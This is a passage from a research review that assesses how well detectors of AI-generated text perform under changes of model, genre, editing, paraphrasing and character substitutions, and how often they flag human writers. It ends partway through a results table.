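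The sampling method affected detection as much as the model did. Detectors did better on text generated with greedy decoding than on randomly sampled text, and the repetition penalty lowered detection rates by up to 38 points. On news articles, Binoculars caught 100% of GPT-4's greedy texts but only 0.1% of those that Mistral's base model sampled with the penalty. Zero-shot scores rely on likely tokens, and the penalty makes a model avoid many of them. Averaged over all settings, text from MPT's base model had a perplexity of 14.0, measured with a LLaMA model, compared with 9.1 for human text.

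The models in RAID are old now, and newer detectors do better on its texts. But even the detector by Zhou and colleagues missed more than half of the GPT-4 texts at its 1% setting.

### Base models and models tuned on one author

Four of the five detectors in the table caught far more text from the chat versions of Mistral and MPT than from the base versions. Both versions generated text from the same titles with the same sampling settings, so the chat versions' extra training probably explains most of the difference.

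In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram often rated text from base models as overwhelmingly human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions. They conclude that detectors respond more to traces of instruction tuning than to any property shared by all machine text. This fits Reinhart and colleagues' finding that base models use most grammatical features at nearly the same rates as humans.

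Further training on human writing can remove those traces. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models that were only prompted, but 3% of those from models fine-tuned on an author's work. Readers with creative-writing degrees tended to like a prompted passage less if it had a high detection score, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for no measurable share. Fine-tuning seems to have removed some of the stylistic habits rather than only hiding them from the detector.

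*When Detection Fails* (2025) reports a similar effect on tweets, where the most evasive fine-tuned version of GPT-4o reduced detector accuracy by nearly 30 points. Human readers were right about 61% of the time when the AI tweets came from a model before fine-tuning, and 54% of the time afterwards.

A low score is therefore good evidence of a human author only if the likely alternative is an ordinary chatbot. That is probably a fair assumption for most student essays, but a much worse one for a publisher worried about imitations of a particular novelist.

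### Unfamiliar genres and languages

Changing only the genre caused some of the largest failures in RAID. RADAR detected over 99% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews.

Tufts and colleagues tested seven detectors on models that were new to them and on datasets that their developers had not used for training or testing. The seven tasks ranged from peer reviews to computer code, and three of them included Spanish, French and Chinese as well as English. Results were generally better in English. At a 1% FPR, the detection rate fell as low as 0% in some settings, and the gap between the best and worst detectors exceeded 95 points. Asking the models to sound human had little effect on detection rates, and when the rates did change, they generally rose.

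Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, give reason to doubt that better detectors would solve this. They fine-tuned plain RoBERTa models on four benchmarks and found that these roughly matched or beat the specialized detectors that the benchmarks' makers had built or recommended. They then tested each model on the other three benchmarks. The table gives detection rates at a 1% FPR.

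| Training benchmark | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE (ten genres, 27 models) | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID (student theses and abstracts) | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE (five genres, 17 models) | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

These rates depend on resetting the threshold for each test benchmark, so a school that kept the original threshold could do even worse. The detector trained on MAGE's ten genres caught under 4% of the AI texts in FAID, so variety in the training data did not guarantee success either.

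Shen and colleagues trained a detector on nine of MAGE's ten genres and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each genre. The average AUROC was still 0.93, but the detector gave 60% of the human texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. It almost never gave an uncertain score, so a teacher could not have used low confidence to spot the errors. Training on several benchmarks at once helped but did not close the gap.

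A small sample from the new genre also helped. Shen and colleagues adapted a detector using ten human and ten AI texts from that genre, then combined the adapted detector's scores with the original's. The average detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 59% to 69%. A school could collect 20 such texts, but the combined detector would still miss nearly a third of AI writing.

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared more types of detector. They trained each on one collection of answers and tested it on another. One was HC3, with answers by ChatGPT, and the other used questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with answers by a Mistral model. They report that every family of detectors lost 5 to 30 points of AUROC (0.05 to 0.30). Their detailed results vary more than that:

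- RoBERTa lost about 3 points, falling from 0.9998 to 0.966 when it moved from the Reddit collection to HC3.
- A tree ensemble using 22 simple style features lost 33 points in the same test, falling from 0.962 to 0.634.
- DeBERTa, trained on HC3, had an AUROC of 0.876 on the Reddit collection but was only 57% accurate, because it gave the human answers there an average score of 0.85.

About 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum, so the two datasets differ less in genre than their names suggest. They differ in the model that generated the text, and perhaps in how each team prepared its texts.

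A further test by Baidya and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar human text hurt detection more than unfamiliar AI text did. RoBERTa, trained on HC3, kept an AUROC of at least 0.976 on HC3 questions when five unfamiliar open models wrote the answers. DeBERTa scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on the Reddit collection, whichever of the five models wrote the AI text. El Attar and colleagues found the reverse for classifiers that use style features, whose performance dropped more with a new model family than with a new kind of text, so neither result is a general rule.

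### The same model and task with different instructions

Changing the model or the genre usually changes several things at once. Kirichenko changed only the wording of the assignment and kept the model and the task the same.

Four systems, running on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks. Each task had a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief and a brief that asked the system to avoid typical features of machine text. Each system wrote two texts per brief, which gave 1,079 texts because one was missing. Adding 803 human texts published before 2022 brought the total to 1,882 documents.

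Kirichenko scored the texts with four procedures. The table shows how the average score changed when the avoidance brief replaced the neutral one.

| Procedure | Average change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Style index with fixed weights, 0–100 | −1.77 | More human |
| Classifier trained on style features, 0–1 | −0.09 | More human |
| Average surprise per token, from a Russian language model | +0.11 | More human |
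| Language model judging by a rubric, 0–100 | +0.52 | More machine-like |

None of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Kirichenko concludes that there is no single measurable "machine-likeness", and that asking which detector is right makes little sense until someone shows that the detectors measure the same thing.

The judge's result only weakly supports this. The judge gave 86% of all documents one of two scores, and its three runs on the same text differed by nearly 5 points on average, about nine times the size of the effect. The classifier's figure covers only one genre, commercial web copy written for search engines.

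Under the avoidance brief, changes in formatting, such as headings and bold text, lowered the style index by 3.4 points, while changes in the prose raised it by 1.7. The pages were plainer, but their sentences were slightly more machine-like by this measure. Two detectors could give different results for such a text if only one of them counted the formatting.

The strict editorial brief raised the index by 3.3 points more than the neutral one did, and it also moved the classifier's output towards "machine". If rigid instructions have the same effect on people, a student who follows a strict template may get a higher detector score than one who writes freely. Kirichenko didn't test this, because only the machine texts came in different versions.

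### Clues from collecting and formatting the texts

Kirichenko's comparison of human and machine texts shares a flaw with many benchmarks. No source supplied both kinds, so a document's source alone could separate them perfectly. A classifier that used 22 style features did slightly worse, with a median AUROC of 0.997, and one that used four formatting features and no information about the wording reached 0.978. But at a fixed threshold, the source-only classifier typically flagged every human document from a source missing from its training data.

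For example, many of the human-written documents came from PDF files, in which a hyphen splits a long word at the end of a line. Kirichenko found 6,955 of these splits in 124 documents, all written by people, and repaired them before the main tests. If a builder leaves them in, a detector can learn to treat split words as a sign of human writing.

Suppose half the human texts in a benchmark contain such splits, so the detector never flags them, but it wrongly flags 2% of the other half. The benchmark would report a false positive rate of 1%. In a school where students submit ordinary typed files, the rate would be 2%.

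Repeated sentences were a similar clue. Even after cleaning, 17 human documents had more than a tenth of their sentences repeated word for word, while no machine document had any repeats. Most of this repetition came from faulty extraction. Repetition makes the similarity between neighbouring sentences more uneven, and the classifier treated unevenness as a sign of a human author. When Kirichenko lengthened texts by duplicating sentences, 109 of 464 verdicts changed, all from machine to human.

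The software that prepares a text can also change the verdict. In Kirichenko's tests, removing emphasis markers flipped the verdict on one document, lowering the estimated probability of machine authorship from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six applicable classifiers. The document was chosen because its verdict was unstable, so the result shows that such a flip can happen but not how often.

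Length is another clue unrelated to style, so Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length. Tufts and colleagues did not match lengths. In their data, human answers averaged 1,052 tokens and AI answers 508, while human summaries averaged 191 tokens and AI summaries 410. They acknowledge that long human texts probably made detection easier, so their low detection rates might have been even lower with matched lengths.

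### Human writers whom detectors flag more often

A detector that performs well on average can still be unfair to a particular group of writers. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints. They ran seven detectors on essays that non-native English speakers wrote for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays and almost none of the American ones.

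The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, probably because people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT change the vocabulary. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their wording, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. A learner who had written an essay unaided could therefore have lowered the risk of being accused by having ChatGPT reword it.

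The vocabulary experiment is stronger evidence than the original comparison, which compared two groups of writers who differed in more than their first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that higher scores for non-native writing may reflect subject matter, the conventions of a discipline or individual habits, so it compares academic texts with their language-edited versions, which keeps the author and the content constant.

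Results for newer detectors conflict. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded to Liang and colleagues by reporting that its false positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Turnitin was reporting on its own product. Kirichenko cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled essays by English learners as machine-written more often. The 2023 rates are too old to describe today's products, but schools with many non-native speakers may still face the problem.

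Formal writing carries a similar risk for native speakers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Dalalah and Dalalah in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, presumably because their formulaic style resembles a model's. Kirichenko's classifier had a median FPR of 6.6% on scientific prose, compared with 3.8% on all human texts. But all the texts marked as formal were scientific, so the higher rate could be due to formality, genre or both. The rate also depended heavily on the training data. When the data contained no commercial web copy, the classifier wrongly flagged 38% of human-written commercial web copy and 52% of human-written scientific texts.

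## Experiments on light editing and on human text rewritten by a model

A detector gives an essay a single score, whether a student wrote it and a model reworded it or the other way around. That score doesn't show who supplied the content and who supplied the wording.

### Four versions of the same text

Perrone and Romano built the ARB benchmark to vary the source of the content while keeping the rewriting step nearly the same. They began with 1,800 human texts of 150–500 words: 600 news articles, 600 stories and 600 web pages. Four small open models then each produced three more versions of every text:

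- a new text on the same topic, based on a summary, a story prompt or the opening sentences of the original;
- a rewrite of the human text;
- a rewrite of the model's own new text.

For both rewrites, Perrone and Romano asked the models to keep the meaning and approximate length but change the wording and sentence structure where possible. Such rewriting goes well beyond proofreading, but it isn't an attempt to fool a detector.

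They ran five detectors on the resulting 23,400 texts. They set the thresholds to allow a 1% FPR on the human texts of each kind and used the same human texts for all three comparisons. The table gives the detection rates.

| Detector | Text straight from a model | AI text rewritten by the same model | Human text rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
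| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-Defense | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| BERT-Defense | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The last two detectors missed nearly everything, so little can be learned from their results about the effect of rewriting. The other three lost 2 to 13 points when a model rewrote its own text, but they caught less than a third of the human texts rewritten by a model. A text is therefore not always detectable just because a model wrote the final wording.

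The detectors may be responding to where the content came from. The design rules out some other explanations, because the two kinds of rewrite covered the same topics, came from the same models and were judged against the same thresholds. They were also similar in length, averaging 227 words for the human texts and 210 for the AI texts.

However, the models changed the human texts more than their own, by 0.60 compared with 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (everything changed). Perrone and Romano therefore don't attribute the whole gap to the origin of the content.

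This difference could have widened or narrowed the gap. Heavier rewriting put more of the model's words into the human texts, which should, if anything, have made them easier to detect. But if the models had changed their own texts just as much, detection rates for those texts might have fallen further. The imbalance would be hard to remove because models tend to change human writing more than AI writing, which is the tendency RAIDAR relies on.

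A plausible explanation for the low detection rates is that a rewrite keeps the human author's names, figures and order of ideas, which are hard for a scoring model to predict. Results on translation, which also keeps the original author's content, fit this explanation. Kirichenko cites CoAT, a Russian-language benchmark on which detection was 62% accurate for machine translations and 99% accurate for freely generated text. But CoAT used different models for different tasks, so it can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model either.

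### Light polishing and the choice of threshold

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, concluded that detectors flag too much human writing that a model has polished. They took 300 human texts, including blogs, emails, speeches and scientific abstracts, and had five models polish each one to 11 degrees, from "extremely minor" changes to major rewriting. A detector based on GLTR flagged 6.8% of the originals but 40.9% of the versions that GPT-4o had polished with extremely minor changes.

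Part of the conflict comes from how the studies label texts. A flag on a polished human text counts as a success in ARB and as an error in Saha and Feizi's study. GLTR did not flag 59% of Saha and Feizi's lightly polished texts, and Fast-DetectGPT did not flag 69% of ARB's rewritten human texts, so the results differ less than the conclusions do.

The thresholds differed too. Saha and Feizi chose the threshold that made each detector most accurate on 300 human and 300 AI texts, which gave most detectors an FPR of between 1% and 8%. If the scores of original and polished texts follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the rise in GLTR's flag rate from 6.8% to 40.9% means that polishing raised the average score by about 1.26 standard deviations. With a threshold set for a 1% FPR, GLTR would then flag only about 14% of the polished texts, close to Binoculars' 15% in ARB.

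The degree of editing explains less. By a similar measure of change, GPT-4o's extremely minor polishing scored 0.15, compared with 0.60 for ARB's rewrites. Saha and Feizi found that heavier editing often made little difference to how many texts were flagged. OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% of texts whether the model was told to change 1% or 75% of the words. But the models did not follow these instructions closely. When GPT-4o was told to change 75% of the words, the measured change averaged only 0.38.

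Small corrections may matter so much because they remove strong evidence of a human writer. In one of Saha and Feizi's examples, polishing turned a blogger's "better then i expected" into "better than I expected". The misspelling, like a rare synonym, makes a text look more human to a detector that uses word probabilities. This could explain why GLTR flagged almost as many texts after extremely minor polishing by Llama 3.1 (39.2%) as by GPT-4o, although Llama 3.1 changed the texts less than half as much.

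A lenient threshold can't explain every result, because Pangram flagged none of the 300 original texts but 43% of those given extremely minor polishing by the older Llama 2. That model probably made larger changes than "extremely minor" suggests, since only 196 of its 300 versions remained after Saha and Feizi removed texts whose meaning had changed too much. Across all the detectors, the average flag rate for extremely minor polishing was 45% with Llama 2 and 25–32% with the other models. Students who ask different models for the same help could therefore face quite different risks of being accused.

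### People editing a model's draft

Human editing of AI text can also make detection much harder. For *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) collected 2,187 answers from ten open models and had experienced editors improve each one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 edited the same answers separately. The table shows how well Binoculars distinguished each version from human answers to the same prompts.

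| Version of the AI answer | Average share changed | Average length in tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 216 | 0.839 |
| Edited by experts | 70% | 184 | 0.612 |
| Edited by GPT-4o | 60% | 94 | 0.782 |
| Edited by Llama 3.1 | 80% | 102 | 0.799 |

The experts and the models changed similar shares of the text, so who did the editing seems to matter more than how much they changed. Length doesn't explain the difference in detection, because the models' versions were only about half as long as the experts', and shorter text is usually harder to detect.

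However, the experts edited heavily. Artemova and colleagues recommended changing 20–40% of each answer, but the experts changed 70% on average, and some reported that rewriting whole sections worked better than editing specific parts. The loss also depended on the detector. Plain log-likelihood, with Qwen2 as the scoring model, fell only from 0.878 to 0.780 after the experts' edits. The study reports no detection rates at a low FPR, so it doesn't show how many edited answers a school would catch if it wanted to avoid false accusations.

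Artemova and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell expert-edited AI answers from unedited ones, this time counting the edited answers as human. The detectors did worst on the answers that the experts had changed least, and the researchers concluded that moderate editing can cause detectors to make errors. But a lightly edited AI draft should score much like the original, and that score is an error only if a few human changes are enough to make the text count as human.

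Ordinary people may edit differently from professionals. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 81 participants. The participants chose writing tasks where their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some texts alone. For the others, they listed details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves.

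The team measured style with a model trained to recognize authors. The model turns each text into a vector, and texts with more similar styles have closer vectors. The team reported effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style (g = 0.55) and away from the model's (g = 0.41). Pangram's scores fell by a similar amount (g = 0.45). Even so, the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to their editors' unaided writing (g = 1.43). They were also more like other participants' edited texts than like their editors' unaided writing (g = 1.14).

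The participants didn't seem to notice the model's style in their edited texts, which they rated as just as representative of their own style as the texts they had written alone. A student could therefore believe that an edited draft had become their own while a detector still picked up the model's style.

The gap of 1.43 may be too large, because each participant wrote alone on some tasks and edited drafts on others, and people may write an apology differently from wedding vows. Participants only had to spend two minutes on each draft, and nobody was going to receive the letters, so someone with more at stake might edit more heavily. A fall in Pangram's average score doesn't show how many texts dropped below its threshold.

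### Estimating how much a model has changed

Saha and Feizi recommend replacing yes-or-no verdicts with ones that reflect the degree of AI involvement. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, built a detector that does this. Three of the four researchers worked for Pangram. They trained it as follows:

1. They collected human-written reviews, stories, news and educational web pages from before 2022.
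2. Three commercial models edited these texts in many ways, from correcting mistakes to rewriting them completely, and also wrote new texts to match.
3. Software measured the distance between each original and its edited version.
4. The team fine-tuned an open language model to predict this distance from the edited version alone.

One of the two distances they tried is:

Δ(x, y) = 1 − cos(x, y)

Here x and y are vectors representing the original and edited texts, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Three people with long experience of AI text judged which of two edited versions a model had changed more, and their judgments agreed moderately well with this measure.

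When someone uses the detector, the original is missing. The best possible prediction is then the average distance over all the originals that could have led to the text:

f(y) = E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y]

Suppose one student writes a paragraph unaided (Δ = 0) and another arrives at the same paragraph after AI editing (Δ = 0.4). If the two histories are equally common, the best score for the paragraph is 0.2, which is wrong for both students. A graded score can indicate how much editing is likely, but it can't recover the history of a particular text. Kirichenko describes origin as a property of the process that produced a text, not of the text itself.

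In a test with three categories (human, AI-edited and AI-generated), EditLens was 90% accurate, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for Pangram's yes-or-no detector. EditLens's macro-F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, which were not in its training data, and to 0.85 on the output of an unfamiliar model. On Saha and Feizi's texts, its scores rose with the degree of polishing, while Pangram's mostly stayed close to 0 or 1.

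EditLens also seems to respond specifically to AI editing, not to editing in general. One round of AI editing raised the average score of human texts by 0.38. It lowered the average score of AI texts by 0.05, while the experts' edits in Beemo lowered it by 0.33. A teacher who allows proofreading could in principle set the threshold above the scores that proofreading usually produces. When Thai and colleagues tested nine editing functions of the writing assistant Grammarly, correcting mistakes produced the lowest scores. But they report accuracy and F1, not detection rates at a 1% FPR, so it is unclear how many honest students would score above such a threshold.

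EditLens can use word choice as one clue because it processes the words themselves. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. The 14 style features in that study did not capture these differences.

A single number still hides where the changes are. *MixDetect* (2026) therefore scores each word and separates the scope of AI editing, Q, from its intensity, M. Their product gives the overall amount:

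S = Q × M

Making light changes throughout a text (Q = 1, M = 0.2) and completely rewriting a fifth of it (Q = 0.2, M = 1) both give S = 0.2, though a teacher might judge them very differently. The overall scores agreed closely with EditLens scores, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. The overall scores barely changed when one person edited another's writing.

Another approach estimates separately who created a text and who edited it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, argue that rules may treat a human text polished by a model differently from an AI text disguised as human, so a detector shouldn't put both in one "mixed" category. Their detector, RACE, infers the creator from the logical structure of the argument and the editor from the style of short segments. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 84% of polished human texts and 75% of disguised AI texts.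 Its average over all four categories was only about three points better than the best existing method's.

### Deciding how much AI text counts

None of these scores settles how much AI involvement is too much. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, argue that every test of a detector should state its answer as a number, τ. A text counts as AI-written if:

AI tokens / all tokens ≥ τ

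An essay with 30% AI tokens counts as AI-written if the threshold τ is 0.1 and as human-written if τ is 0.5, so whether flagging it is a false positive depends on τ.

To collect realistic texts, Dycke and colleagues recorded 99 people writing with and without a model's help. The software logged every change, so the team knew where each token came from. On average, the 362 texts they kept had 51% AI tokens and switched between human and AI wording about 23 times. By contrast, in two widely used collections of AI-edited human text, every text counted as AI-written, including some with no AI tokens.

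The choice of τ greatly affected the results. For the same log-likelihood detector, varying τ between 0.1 and 0.5 changed the F1 score by 0.07 on the recorded texts and by as much as 0.8 on another collection. This is partly because a higher τ leaves fewer AI texts to find, and F1 depends on how common they are.

The choice of τ can also make a false positive rate look worse than it is. With τ at 0.5, GPTZero had an FPR of 11.5% and Pangram 15.5%. But the "human" texts in this test included some that were up to half AI-written, and Dycke and colleagues counted a verdict of "mixed" as a flag. Correctly calling a 40% AI text "mixed" therefore counted as a false positive. These rates don't measure how often the detectors flag text written without AI.

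Measuring AI use as a share of tokens works best when people and models write separate passages. Thai and colleagues point out that when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, every sentence combines the person's ideas with the model's wording, so words can't sensibly be assigned to one or the other. Dycke and colleagues label human words that a model has corrected as "mixed", and their formula doesn't count these as AI tokens. A human essay that a model had corrected throughout could therefore have an AI share near zero, so anyone applying a rule based on τ also has to decide how to count such words.

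Many universities care more about what a student used a model for than about how much of the text is AI-generated. Dycke and colleagues tested detectors against this kind of policy by allowing sentences that came from requests to polish the language and counting only the other AI sentences as violations. GPTZero's F1 score on individual sentences fell from 0.87 to 0.26, and Pangram's from 0.85 to 0.25. Both products analyze only the finished text, which seldom shows whether the student asked for better grammar or for an argument.

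## Experiments on paraphrasing and small changes to the wording

Researchers use software to reword AI texts and compare a detector's results before and after. Software can reword thousands of texts in the same way, whereas human editors differ a lot in how much they change, which makes it hard to see how rewording alone affects the results.

### DIPPER and the first large test

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built DIPPER, a language model that paraphrases whole paragraphs and can also reorder their content. Many later studies have used it. They trained DIPPER on novels with more than one English translation, because two translations of a paragraph have the same meaning but different wording.

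The team generated 300-token passages with three models, paraphrased them and measured detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. On text from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 70.3% to 28.7% after the mildest paraphrasing and to 4.6% after the strongest. Even at that strength, 94% of the paraphrases were closer in meaning to the original than two human translations of the same paragraph are to each other on average.

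DetectGPT looks for text near a local peak of a model's log probability. Rewording the text with a different model moves it off the peak, so further small changes lower the log probability less reliably.

The other detectors caught less of the text even before paraphrasing. Paraphrasing lowered the detection rate of OpenAI's 2023 classifier from 21.6% to 14.8% on the same texts, and GPTZero's from 13.9% to 1.2%. DetectGPT caught none of GPT-3.5's continuations of Wikipedia passages at a 1% FPR, even before paraphrasing. Its well-known fall from 70.3% to 4.6% therefore shows the effect of paraphrasing only on an older model's text, since DetectGPT was already failing on the newer model's.

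### Searching a log of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence against paraphrasing: searching the provider's log of its model's past outputs. If y is a vector representing the suspect text's meaning and yᵢ represents the i-th stored text, the score is:

score = max over i of cos(y, yᵢ)

An unaltered output scores 1 because it matches its own entry. A paraphrase scores lower but usually stays close to its source, since paraphrasing preserves most of the meaning. In the team's tests, an ordinary keyword search worked better than comparing vectors.

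When the log grew from one million to 15 million texts, the share of paraphrases the search caught at a 1% FPR fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for texts based on old books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for texts based on Wikipedia. A popular chatbot's log would be far larger and contain more accidental matches, so rates in practice might be lower. The search also needs about 50 tokens to work well. With 20 tokens, it caught less than a quarter of the paraphrases.

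Krishna and colleagues argue that the mathematical limit based on total variation distance doesn't apply here, because the search doesn't depend on how human the text sounds. The detector searches the log for particular texts that the model has already written, rather than comparing everything a model might write with everything a person might write. A person would almost never produce one of the logged texts by chance.

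A match can still be a false positive. Sadasivan and colleagues note that if someone asks the model to reword a student's own essay, the reworded version enters the log and the student's original then matches it. In their test, this caused a false flag every time. Students who asked a chatbot to polish their own work could create the same match by accident. A log also stores users' private conversations, and it can't cover open models that people run on their own computers.

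### Paraphrasing more than once

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the log search on AI-written news passages that they had paraphrased with DIPPER up to five times, each time rewording the previous version. The search caught nearly all the passages after one round but only about 60% after five. Each paraphrase loses a little of the meaning, and these losses add up, so the text becomes less similar to the stored original.

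Repeated paraphrasing also lowered the quality of the text somewhat. Human raters gave 70% of the first-round paraphrases one of the top two marks on a five-point scale for preserving the content, compared with 61% of those from the fifth round. The basic facts mostly survived. A language model answered 97% of questions correctly from a set of original passages and 95.5% after five rounds.

Trained detectors held up better than zero-shot ones in the same study. After a small paraphraser reworded GPT-2's text once, sentence by sentence, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598. The detection rate of OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector at a 1% FPR fell only from 100% to about 92%, but that detector had the advantage of being trained on GPT-2's output. Sadasivan and colleagues also suspect that the training data for some detectors included the human articles in the test.

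Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) repeated the exercise with a newer model in *PADBen*. They took about 16,000 human sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a counterpart to each from its opening words. Gemini and other models then paraphrased the counterparts either once or three times. The table gives AUROCs for detectors that compared pairs of sentences.

| Detector | Human sentence or AI sentence | Human sentence or AI sentence paraphrased three times | Paraphrased human sentence or paraphrased AI sentence |
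|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.910 | 0.909 | 0.748 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.787 | 0.606 | 0.503 |
| GLTR | 0.436 | 0.482 | 0.529 |
| Binoculars | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.505 |

According to the paper's abstract, detectors fail "catastrophically" on repeatedly paraphrased text, but RADAR's score barely changed. RADAR was trained against a paraphraser, and a paraphrased sentence is still a model's writing. Binoculars and GLTR did no better than guessing even on unparaphrased sentences, so their results can't show the effect of paraphrasing. A single sentence is very little text to judge, and when RADAR scored sentences one at a time, it caught only about 6% of the AI-written ones at a 1% false positive rate, with or without paraphrasing.

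In the harder test in the last column, a model had reworded both sentences, and even RADAR lost much of its ability to identify the one a person had originally written. This fits the low detection rates that Perrone and Romano found for rewritten human text.

### Making the same changes to human text

People also paraphrase and reformat their own writing, but most experiments alter only the AI texts and compare them with untouched human ones. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, a study from October 2026, Shill and Nandi made the same changes to both kinds of text. They took 1,440 human and 720 AI documents from each of two collections, the RAID benchmark and DetectRL. They set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on unaltered human text and kept it fixed.

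The table gives the results on RAID for one pass through DIPPER. The AUROC after paraphrasing measures how well the detector separates paraphrased AI text from unaltered human text, as in earlier studies. The last column gives the share of paraphrased human texts that the detector flagged.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Human texts flagged after |
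|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.83 | 0.91 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 0.76 | 0.91 | 58% | 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with the smallest GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 38% | 26% | 7% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.81 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 23% | 7% | 0% |
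| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa trained on HC3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

For five detectors, the AUROC rose while the detection rate fell. This can happen because DIPPER leaves its own style on every text, which makes the scores of AI texts more alike. Suppose nearly all human texts score between −1 and 1, and the detector flags any text that scores above 2. Seven of ten AI texts score 5, and the other three, from models with unusual word choices, score −2. The detector catches seven, and the AUROC is about 0.7. After paraphrasing, six of the ten score 2.5 and four score 1.5. Almost every AI text now scores higher than almost every human text, so the AUROC is close to 1, but the detector catches only six.

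Paraphrasing also changed the results for human texts. Binoculars flagged 14% of them after paraphrasing, close to the 15% that Perrone and Romano found when other models rewrote human text. When both the human and AI texts were paraphrased, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.81, down from 0.85 before any paraphrasing. Across both collections and all the changes tested, the usual comparison showed 31 statistically significant improvements in AUROC, but none remained significant when both kinds of text had the same change.

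Shill and Nandi conclude that DIPPER no longer evades most detectors. On DetectRL, paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the detection rate for five of the nine detectors, including Binoculars, whose rate rose from 73% to 78%. The result probably differs from the 2023 one mainly because the detectors are different. DetectGPT relies on a probability peak that any rewording disturbs, while Binoculars measures how predictable the wording is, and DIPPER's wording is fairly predictable.

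The conclusion doesn't extend to every way of rewording a text. DetectRL also includes back-translation, in which software translates a text into another language and back. This cut Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 9% and log-likelihood's from 42% to 1%. Back-translation also made human texts look less machine-like, so these detectors could still partly separate the two kinds of text, but only with a threshold suited to back-translated text, which a checker wouldn't know to use. RADAR's detection rate stayed at about 42%, but it flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts.

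Both collections date from 2024, and their texts come from models such as GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The choice of model affected most detectors more than any change to the text did. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's most predictable texts from human writing perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.43 on randomly sampled text from MPT's base model. That gap is three times its largest loss from any alteration on RAID. The percentages for today's chatbots could therefore be quite different, although the reasons for the changes should still apply.

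When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate for AI texts rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, and it still flagged only about 1% of human texts. Binoculars' results were stable at every length tested.

### Synonyms and small slips

The study's other changes were smaller than a full paraphrase, but several impaired detection far more. The next table gives the share of RAID texts flagged after three of these changes, at the same thresholds as before. "Invisible" means zero-width characters placed between the letters, and "look-alike" means letters from other alphabets that resemble Latin ones.

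| Detector | AI, unaltered | AI, synonyms | AI, invisible | Human, invisible | AI, look-alike | Human, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
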